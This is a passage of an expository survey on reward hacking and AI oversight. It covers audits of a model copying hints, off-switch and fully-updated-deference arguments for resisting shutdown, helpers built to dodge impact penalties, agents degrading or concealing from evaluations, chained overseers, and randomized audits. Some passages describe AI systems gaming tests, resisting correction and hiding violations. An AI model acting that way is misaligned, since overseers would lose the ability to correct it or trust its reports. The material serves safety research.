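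q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The effect of the initial errors fades, but constant pressure can sustain some errors. If D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, the bound on q approaches 10 percent. If designers double λ and D stays the same, the bound approaches 5 percent.

Full coverage is hard to achieve, but it is not strictly necessary. Auditing some errors can be enough if suppressing them also suppresses the others. Designers can also audit at random and weight each error they find by one divided by its chance of being audited, which makes the estimate correct on average. This guarantee does not hold for errors that no audit could reach, or if the audits are systematically wrong.

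Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a rule in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only the last pair was correct, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model had seen examples of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejected.

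| Training | Accepted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With audits of half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| With audits of a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, versus about 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler correction that pushed directly against the audited errors ended up just as accurate as the refined one, so the audits mattered more than the refinement. The refined correction did improve faster, with 85.0 percent of answers correct after five rounds, versus 65.6 percent for the simpler one.

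This experiment was an easy case for audits. The model had one obvious shortcut, so catching it a few times taught the model to avoid it everywhere. A short program could also decide whether any answer was correct, whereas on real work an audit may require an expert to spend a day reading code. The experiment suggests that designers may be able to check only a sample of answers, but they still need to be able to tell whether those answers meet the goal.

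### Detecting tampering and seeing through it

Researchers can compare detection and judgement more precisely in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Making classifiers resist these changes has proved very hard, so many researchers have tried to detect altered images instead. Noticing that someone has tampered with a picture of a cat seems easier than recognising the cat despite the tampering.

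Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the advantage is limited. A detector there is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or refuses. A robust classifier cannot refuse, so it has to give the right label every time.

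From any detector that is robust at distance ε, Tramèr constructs a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within distance ε/2 for one that it does not refuse, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search must find an image that the detector labels, because the original is within range and the detector labels it. Any other image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

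The reverse also holds. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by refusing any image that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but reliably correct only one.

The constructed classifier needs no extra training data, but its search would take far too long in practice. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector was reported to have 75 percent accuracy against alterations of size 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75 percent accuracy at size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30 percent at that size.

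These claims could in principle have been true if unlimited computing time makes robust classification easier. Tramèr knew of no way to use the extra time for that, and cites evidence that the main limit is data. A likelier explanation is that most of the designers had tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks, not against attacks aimed at the detector itself. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors. Where designers had proved their robustness figures mathematically, the results closely matched the theorem, with 37 percent accuracy for a detector and 39 percent for a classifier at half the distance.

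The theorem does not apply directly to gaming tests because it requires a measure of distance. Programs have no suitable natural one, since changing a single character can make a working program worthless. Even for images, detectors have a real advantage over classifiers because they can handle alterations twice as large. The warning about fixed attacks does apply to gaming tests. In the previous section, a monitor that used only the words in the code did well on finished solutions but failed once training optimised against it.

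### Gaming and real improvement

People also adapt to the rules used to judge them, sometimes in ways the rules' designers wanted. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more, which is improvement if it makes them better engineers and gaming if it changes only the company's opinion of them.

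The company may not be able to tell from its existing data which of these is happening. Suppose half of all applicants contribute, and 80 percent of contributors are skilled, compared with 20 percent of the others. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may like to contribute, and either explanation fits these figures. If everyone starts contributing, the share of skilled applicants rises from 50 to 80 percent in the first case and stays at 50 percent in the second.

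Miller and colleagues therefore define improvement as the average change in true quality caused by people's response to the rule. A rule that produces no such gain encourages gaming. Telling improvement from gaming requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if people had not responded to the rule.

They also prove that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. Imagine a procedure that always finds a rule that encourages improvement, whenever one exists. Someone who knows that two factors are directly linked, but not which causes which, can make one of them the target and let people change only the other. The procedure will find a rule if the changeable factor affects the target, and will report failure if it does not. One question per link reveals the direction of every cause, which observation alone generally cannot do. (The proof assumes that people can always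 change a cause in some way that improves its effect on average.)

However, a rule does not have to reward causes. The company could reward contributions even if they have no effect on skill, as long as the easiest way to contribute more is to become a better engineer. Tests for a coding agent work the same way. Passing a test does not make a program work, but rewarding passes encourages good programs as long as writing one is the easiest way to pass. When a shortcut becomes easier, the same reward encourages gaming.

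Miller and colleagues stress that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", because people can discover causes by experiment. The company could ask a random group of applicants to contribute for a year and then compare their skill with the other applicants' skill. But this experiment requires a way to measure skill, so it also depends on being able to judge the goal.

A weaker aim is sometimes achievable. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (*Who's Gaming the System?*, 2024) studied American health insurers, which receive more government money when they report more diagnoses for their customers. Some report unjustified diagnoses, which costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. An insurer that reports many diagnoses may be gaming, or it may have sicker customers. Without knowing the true rate of illness, nobody can calculate how willing a particular insurer is to game.

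Someone comparing the raw figures can even suspect the wrong insurer. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the first insurer has a true diagnosis rate of 5 percent and reports 10, while the second has a true rate of 12 percent and reports about 14. The second looks worse, although the first exaggerates more. Chang and colleagues prove that one can still rank insurers correctly by estimating what each would report for the same customers. With the second insurer's customers, the first would report 17 percent, compared with the second's 14.

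The ranking does not require the true rates, so in this respect recognising gaming is easier than judging the goal. But it rests on strong assumptions, including that insurers face the same payments and the same kinds of cost for exaggerating, and that the data record every relevant difference between their customers. It also does not measure the overall level of gaming, because if all insurers exaggerated equally, none would stand out. It is best used to decide which insurers to audit first.

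### When checking is easier than doing

Judging a result can be far easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. A false sudoku solution is easy to recognise because any solution is easy to judge. Tests for gaming are hard to build where people struggle to judge the work itself, whether or not the work is hard to do.

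The difficulty of checking also depends on what the producer has to supply. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. A checker that must handle any program an optimiser submits therefore has a harder task than one that sees only simple programs. Designers can make checking easier by rejecting any program submitted without a proof that it stops.

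Formal proofs are the best case, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for mathematics, however long or ingenious the proof is. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, from the research group Epoch AI, states each conjecture in Lean and requires a model to prove either the conjecture or its negation. Epoch AI decided against asking for concrete objects, such as graphs or algorithms, that a program could test. Most open problems do not involve finding such an object, and even when one exists, the tests produce both false positives and false negatives.

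A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the writer meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the person writing it in Lean forgets to require that the second number be prime. The statement is then trivial to prove, because every such number is 2 plus another number. The checker would correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. A human mathematician would probably wonder why a famous problem had become so easy, but an automated prover might submit the proof anyway.

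In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended "challenge files", which fix the exact statement that a proof must establish, but warned that the statement itself could be wrong. The file prevents the prover from substituting an easier statement, but someone who understands the conjecture still has to read the file and decide whether the file states it correctly. Reading one statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and it only has to happen once, however many proofs are submitted.

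## When the system can influence how its goal is set

In the cases so far, the designers fixed the criterion and the optimiser searched for ways to satisfy it. Some researchers propose instead that the AI start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. This seems to remove the need to write down an exact goal, but it also gives the system a new way to score well, by influencing what it learns.

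### Treating the goal as unknown

The standard model is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the prior, which is how likely each value was at the start. The robot therefore gains by finding out what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it.

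In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human makes two paperclips, the best choice if only her own items counted, the robot infers that she clearly prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth slightly less, but they give the robot better information. It infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

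The same idea applies to a written goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt, but she forgets that there might be lava. Her training map has no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have led to the same route as the one she wrote, and the robot cannot tell which she meant.

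Formally, the probability that Alice writes a particular proxy, given what she really wants, is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training map),

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot reasons backwards from the proxy to a probability for each possible true reward. It then chooses a route that does well even under the worst of the plausible rewards, and so avoids the lava. Maximising the average would not have this effect, because a robot that does so behaves as if it were certain of the average reward function.

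Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a simple loophole. Two sensors always agree about the terrain in training, but on the test map one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally may drive onto the lava, whereas their robot goes to the square that both sensors identify as the target. The coding agent could reason similarly. When its designers chose the test score, code that passed the tests also worked properly, because nobody was rewriting the tests. The agent would therefore distrust a score of 1.00 from rewritten tests, even if nobody had banned rewriting them.

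This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method did less well when the robot received terrain information only through a classifier that had to label lava as grass, dirt or target. It also depends on the robot's set of possible rewards including the true one, or something close to it.

### Why an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

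Uncertainty can also give an AI a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game in which a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 7, because she stops the plan only when it is bad. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot does better by bypassing her once e exceeds 0.3.

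A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 does better to bypass the human if she ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about the human's preferences has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. Sometimes people don't want the robot to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is certain and wrong has the same reason to bypass the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, when the human is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

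*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together ensure such an agent shuts down when it should. The agent must notice the instruction and be able to carry it out, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. The agent must also know everything the human has observed. This last condition is hard to meet, since people may want to stop a machine because they have seen something it has missed.

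### An agent that chooses whom to ask

In these models the robot can learn θ but cannot change it. A real system learns from what people say, and it can also influence what they say. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while trying to earn reward. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, given the agent's full history of actions and observations.

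They define two ways in which an agent can have too much control over this process:

- **Riggable:** the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions it may end up with.
- **Influenceable:** the agent's history does more than provide evidence about facts that already determine the right reward function.

A process is uninfluenceable if its probabilities have the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

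where R is a reward function, h is the history and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history tells the agent which environment it is in, and the environment determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one.

Their example is a child choosing between two careers. The child will adopt the goal recommended by the first parent it asks. The banker's goal is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

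| What the child knows beforehand | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the last case, the child asks its mother and earns 10 instead of 1. It has learned nothing, because it picked its goal by picking whom to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, because it prefers a reward of 9 to a reward of 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0).

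An agent may also avoid asking what its goal is. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, its learning rule gave each of the two possible goals a probability of one half, so it could take the money and count this as worth 4.9. Under the goal both parents would have given it, the agent scored −0.1, but it could have scored 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

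### What unriggability guarantees

With an unriggable learning process, the agent's actions do not change the average of the reward functions it may learn. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with such a process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than another under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent to choose such a policy.

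An agent can still abuse an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the probability that the agent is rewarded for a white win is one half either way. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

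Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. This offers only limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process may involve strange goals. For the child whose parents answer independently, one such process uses 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's whenever both parents would say "banker", a goal that neither parent recommended.

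Uninfluenceability gives stronger protection, and designers can obtain it by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope within the next hour has a reason to write one itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward function someone would have written had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is no evidence of what that person would have written.

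The drawback is that people can no longer freely revise the learning process while the agent runs. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that allows such revision will almost certainly be riggable, so the safer kind requires "that much be sorted out rigorously in advance". For example, if the rule is to ask a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent". The designers still have to specify how the agent finds its goal, even though they no longer have to specify the goal itself exactly.

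### Fully updated deference

A rule for learning the goal can be wrong even if the agent has no influence over it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty then provides only temporary protection. Suppose an AI thinks two goals are equally likely to be right, and believes that people know which one is. As invented values, say that compromising between the goals is worth 4, letting people pursue the right one is worth 6, and having the AI pursue the right one is worth 10. The AI would rather shut down and let people pursue the right goal than compromise. But it does better still if it avoids shutdown, watches people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursues that goal itself.

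If people's real goal is not among the candidates, the AI will eventually settle on a wrong one. Once it has taken all the evidence into account, it learns nothing new from people's further objections. It may also resist them earlier, since it can foresee that it will learn more later. By default, it has a similar reason to resist changes to its learning rule, because a new rule would lead it to a different goal.

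Making the AI believe that it cannot learn the right goal by watching people does not help, because it would then have no reason to defer to them. The AI defers because it expects people's actions to reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem through the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

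*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect. A system chooses between a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ to people, and a safe one, worth 1. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. In one game out of ten, a sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is above 1 for both values of θ, so nothing the human tells the system about θ can change its choice.

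When θ is 1, people lose 50 from the risky action. This happens in 5 percent of games and lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can add to it. Adding a shutdown instruction makes no difference if the faulty system can decide whether to follow it. Hard-coding obedience to the instruction raises the average to 0.9, but this fails if the system can avoid the state in which the shutdown button works.

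### Replies from defenders of assistance games

Defenders reply that the prior is at fault, not the idea of deference. They argue that if the candidate goals include people's real goal and the AI learns correctly, it is right to refuse shutdown when refusing serves that goal better. They also expect some uncertainty to remain in practice, because no AI will learn everything about what people want. Some hope that methods for learning human values can keep pace with AI capabilities, so that the current best guess about those values is always good enough for the systems in use.

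Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch remains useful even if the robot knows the human's goal exactly, because the human may know a fact that the robot does not. But the robot benefits from this only if it recognises that the human may know more.

Learning the goal does make the designers' task easier. Arbital concedes that a rule for arriving at human values from enough evidence is plausibly much simpler than a description of the values themselves. But including the real goal among the candidates is not enough, because the rule must also specify how behaviour reveals goals. When a client rejects a program, the agent may have misunderstood the request or the client may have made a mistake. If the rule sets the rate of client mistakes too high, the agent will discount fair complaints, and more complaints of the same kind may not correct the error. The training record in the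 previous section had a similar gap, because more verdicts from the same verifier could not show which verdicts were wrong.

Recent work has made assistance games more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can handle a complex one, where an assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without knowing beforehand what it should look like. The paper argues that ordinary training on human ratings discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions, because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes the usual assumption that both players know the prior. Researchers are getting better at solving the game once someone has supplied the prior, but fully updated deference is mainly an objection to relying on whoever supplies it.

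### A penalty that names the agent

An agent can also leave the wording of its goal alone and change what the words cover. Impact penalties are an example. They are meant to stop an agent from changing the world more than its task requires, and some of them do this by limiting the agent's power. The attainable utility penalty, for instance, compares what the agent could achieve now with what it could have achieved had it done nothing:

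penalty = Σ wₖ |Vₖ(now) − Vₖ(had it done nothing)|.

Here Vₖ is the best score the agent could get on test goal k, and wₖ is the weight of that goal. The definition refers to "the agent", so Stuart Armstrong examined what happens when the agent builds a helper.

Suppose one test goal is stacking boxes, and if the agent did nothing now, it would still be able to stack 10 a day. Instead, it builds a helper that can stack 1,000. If the helper obeyed every request, the agent's measured ability would rise to 1,000 and the penalty would be large. So the agent disables its own arms and designs the helper to stack exactly 10 boxes a day when asked. The agent can still get 10 boxes stacked, so this part of the penalty is zero. The helper can use the rest of its strength on the main task.

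With this loophole, a penalty for both gains and losses of power still prevents losses but largely fails to prevent gains, which are usually what designers fear most. The agent and helper together can do at least as much as the agent alone, so if the penalty requires the agent to keep an ability, the pair keeps it too. But a limit on how much ability the agent may gain does not limit the pair.

Armstrong concludes that a helper probably could neutralise most of the attainable utility penalty. It would not neutralise relative reachability, which penalises losing the ability to reach states of the world, or a penalty that measures changes in the world without referring to the agent's abilities. Designers could try to repair the attainable utility penalty by counting the abilities of "the agent and anything it builds to help it", but they would then have to define what counts as building a helper,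 and the agent would have a reason to find help that falls outside the definition.

### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

Wang and Huang, who showed that agents neglect qualities their evaluation does not cover, also consider agents that reduce its coverage. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent shifts effort towards what the evaluation measures but leaves the evaluation as it is. In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also puts effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Their definition of the Campbell regime does not include modifying the evaluator's code, so the o3 run that disabled its timer would not count.

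Let B be the agent's total resources, which represent its capability. If the agent spends m of them on degrading the evaluation, B − m remains for the work itself. The number of qualities the evaluation covers then falls from K₀ to K₀ − h(m), where h describes how effective this spending is. Wang and Huang conjecture that there is a threshold B* below which the agent spends everything on the work and above which it spends some on degrading the evaluation.

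Their argument relies on diminishing returns. An agent with few resources gains a great deal from each extra unit of work, so manipulating the evaluation is not worthwhile. As its resources grow, extra work adds less, and at some point the agent should gain more from manipulation. They also conjecture that just above this threshold, a more capable agent may leave its designers worse off, because the damage to the evaluation can outweigh the additional work.

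Neither conjecture has a proof. Wang and Huang say that a complete proof would have to show that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability. Whether it does depends on the exact form of h and of the agent's payoff. They also assume that the evaluation's coverage never increases as the agent becomes more capable, because more capable agents produce more complex work. They call this assumption plausible but not undeniable. One reason to doubt it is that a capable agent can supply evidence, such as a formal proof, that makes its work easier to check.

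A more serious gap is that the agent in their basic model has no reason to degrade the evaluation. The agent gives a quality less weight once the evaluation stops covering it. Removing a quality therefore lowers the most the agent can achieve by its own measure, and the effort spent on removing it lowers that further, so an agent of any capability would choose m = 0. The conjecture needs another assumption, for example that a confused evaluator awards points for quality that is not there. Some real evaluators probably do this, as when a person approves a long program they cannot follow. Whether a threshold exists would then depend on how quickly those unearned points grow with capability.

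## Who checks the checker, and where the chain can end

If an evaluator might credit work with quality it lacks, the designers have a reason to check its verdicts. A second judge can review the first, and a person can review the second. But the reviewers may have the same weakness as the judges they review, and there is an argument that they always will.

### The regress argument

The argument has four premises:

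1. Every test for gaming is a proxy. It responds to signs of gaming, such as an edited test file, and not to gaming itself.
2. Enough optimisation against a proxy finds its loopholes.
3. Designers repair a loophole in a test by adding a further test.
4. Something gains by passing the further test, so it faces optimisation too.

It follows that no test in the chain is safe, however many the designers add.

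Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar conclusion about evaluators in general. Every evaluator treats some inputs as identical and cannot judge differences it does not detect. Finding what it misses takes a sharper evaluator, which has limits of its own. There is no warning when an evaluator is too crude for the task, because its pass looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one.

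*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats the problem formally, using a tower of AI systems in which each supervises the one below. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a supervisor will keep working correctly forever, and any supervisor added on top has the same problem. So no finite tower gives an algorithmic guarantee about the system at the bottom.

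That result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns an unlimited future. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves a related theorem for deterministic systems in a fixed environment, and points out that one can check any fixed number of steps by simulating them. Nobody can simulate a real agent's whole environment, but designers mostly want to know whether this month's training produced honest work, which requires good evidence rather than a guarantee about all time.

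Whether the regress matters in practice depends on what each level contributes by itself. Suppose each person in a line can repay a debt only if the next person pays first. Making the line longer produces no money. A regress like this is vicious because no level is sound unless the next one is. A chain of AI judges has the same problem if the only reason to believe each judge is that the next one approves of it.

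A regress can also be harmless. A proofreader who catches nine typos in ten improves a book even if nobody checks the proofreader. Similarly, a chain of gaming tests can be useful if each level is easier to get right than the one before, or is optimised against less heavily. Training may run an agent against the first test a million times, while the designers consult the second test once a month.

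Checking is not always easier at higher levels, though. If a judge flags an edited file, a reviewer can confirm it by opening the file, but if the judge passes the work, the reviewer has to repeat the search for anything the judge may have missed. jessicat (2016) notes in *Informed oversight* that it can be hard even for an overseer smarter than the agent to reward it properly. A brilliant essayist may give top marks to a plagiarised essay because they don't recognise the source.

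Designers can also repair a test without adding another judgement. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that a system cannot reliably diagnose its own failure, because the diagnosis would rely on the processing that has failed, and that monitoring the monitors repeats the problem. It proposes a stop that interrupts the system directly, without deliberation. A fuse and a hard limit on an agent's spending are simple examples. Such a stop limits the damage, but it cannot distinguish gaming from honest work, so it cannot set a reward.

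### Independent and shared misses

Suppose several checkers examine the same work, each misses 10 percent of loopholes, and gaming gets through only if they all miss it. If their errors are independent, the miss rates multiply.

Now suppose instead that 5 percent of loopholes fool every checker, perhaps because they all learned from the same data. Each checker still misses 10 percent overall, so it independently misses about 5.3 percent of the rest. With k checkers, the share that gets through is

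γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ,

where γ is the share of loopholes that fool everyone (0.05) and q is each checker's miss rate on the others (0.053).

| Checkers | Gaming missed, independent errors | Gaming missed, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

Two checkers with unrelated errors do better than a thousand that share a blind spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, base this on a reliability engineering formula for backup components that fail together, which they apply to AI auditors. They cite a panel of nine language-model judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. For checkers that each miss 10 percent, that much overlap would allow a shared blind spot of up to 4.6 percent. The comparison is rough, since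 those judges rated texts rather than auditing agents.

For the same reason, the number of existing checkers matters less than what a new one can detect. Mahran proves that adding a monitor sharpens an evaluation only if the new monitor can distinguish two inputs that no existing monitor can.

The table also holds only if loopholes turn up at random. If the checkers' verdicts set the reward, training pushes the model toward loopholes that all the checkers miss, just as it would push the model to exploit a single monitor's systematic errors. Once the model has found such a loophole, the miss rate approaches 100 percent regardless of the number of checkers.

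### Chains of overseers

These checkers all look at the same work, so only one of them needs to catch a problem. A chain in which each overseer vouches for the next is more fragile, because a single failure breaks it. Some AI developers still hope to control very capable systems this way, with a system they already trust overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still.

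Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed. They first measured single steps, using games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers.
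- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a flaw in a program that must still pass its original tests, and the overseer inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates.

They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)),

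so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped overseers more than opponents. In Backdoor Code it helped opponents more, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors fooled the overseer about as often as those of weaker models.

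A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated this for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game. The chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. In general, success became less likely as the gap grew.

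Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more places to fail. Suppose that both sides gain one rating point in the game for every point of general ability, and that the overseer has an advantage of b points over an equally able opponent. With a total gap of 400 points and n steps, the opponent's rating at each step exceeds the overseer's by 400/n − b. The formula then gives these chances for the whole chain:

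| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

Extra steps only do harm unless the overseer has an advantage, in which case two steps are best here, although the second adds little. Engels and colleagues prove that as the overseer's advantage grows without limit, the best number of steps approaches the gap times ln(10)/400, which is about 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 23 for a gap of 4,000. Intermediate overseers can therefore use an advantage the defence already has, but they cannot create one.

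A chain of checkers that works for one generation of systems also has to work for the next. If each generation's chain has a 94 percent chance of succeeding and any failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure altogether drops below half after 12 generations.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the models date from early 2025 or before and deceived only because a prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues simulated single steps, not whole chains, and their formula treats the steps as independent. If one flaw breaks every step, a chain fails only about as often as a single step. But if a fooled overseer then helps the next system cheat, later steps are harder than the formula assumes. The qualitative result is more reliable, because it depends only on multiplying the chances.

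### Random audits

Designers could also replace layers of constant checking with occasional audits and heavy penalties. In the standard economic theory of crime, people obey a rule if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it, so a heavier penalty allows rarer inspection. A person's wealth limits how large a fine can be, but the provider of an AI agent writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes.

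Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when this works for agents that can hide what they did. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and also chooses how thoroughly to conceal a violation. Let g be the gain from the violation, c the cost of concealing it, a the probability of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects the concealed violation, and S the sanction. The violation is worthwhile if, for some level of concealment,

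g − c − a × S × d > 0.

To deter it, a × S must be at least as large as (g − c)/d at every level of concealment.

Suppose a violation gains the agent 10. An audit detects it 80 percent of the time if the agent leaves it in the open, and 10 percent of the time if the agent gives up 4 of that gain to hide it. To deter the open violation, a × S (the audit rate times the sanction) must be at least 10/0.8 = 12.5. To deter the hidden one, it must be at least 6/0.1 = 60. A provider could deter both by auditing every job with a sanction of 60, or one job in 100 with a sanction of 6,000.

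Rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence survives concealment. If the agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 4, then d is zero and the violation gains 6 whatever the sanction or the audit rate.
- The agent cannot learn beforehand which jobs the provider will audit. If it can find out for a cost of 1, it breaks the rules only on the other jobs and gains 10(1 − a) − 1 on average. The provider then has to audit at least 90 percent of jobs, and a larger sanction makes no difference because the agent never risks it.
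- The provider can scale the sanction. If a caught agent merely loses the 10 it gained, the hidden violation is still worth 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5 when the provider audits every job.

When evidence is easy to erase, the remaining options are to protect it, make concealment harder, or make violations less attractive, for instance by giving the agent some credit for stopping.

Stronger auditing can also lower the catch rate, the chance of detecting an agent that still breaks the rules. Suppose the sanction in the example is 20. If the provider audits a quarter of jobs, an open violation is worth 10 − 0.25 × 20 × 0.8 = 6 to the agent and a hidden one 5.5, so the agent does not hide its violations. The catch rate is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent. If the provider audits half of all jobs, an open violation is worth 2 and a hidden one 5, so the agent hides its violations and the catch rate falls to 5 percent.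 The provider audits twice as many jobs but catches a quarter as many violations, which it could easily mistake for better behaviour. Gans and Holden show that the harm done by agents that continue to break the rules can also rise.

They apply the model to an incident in July 2026. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations already had the answers, but kept attacking other systems because they wrongly expected a check on how they had obtained them.

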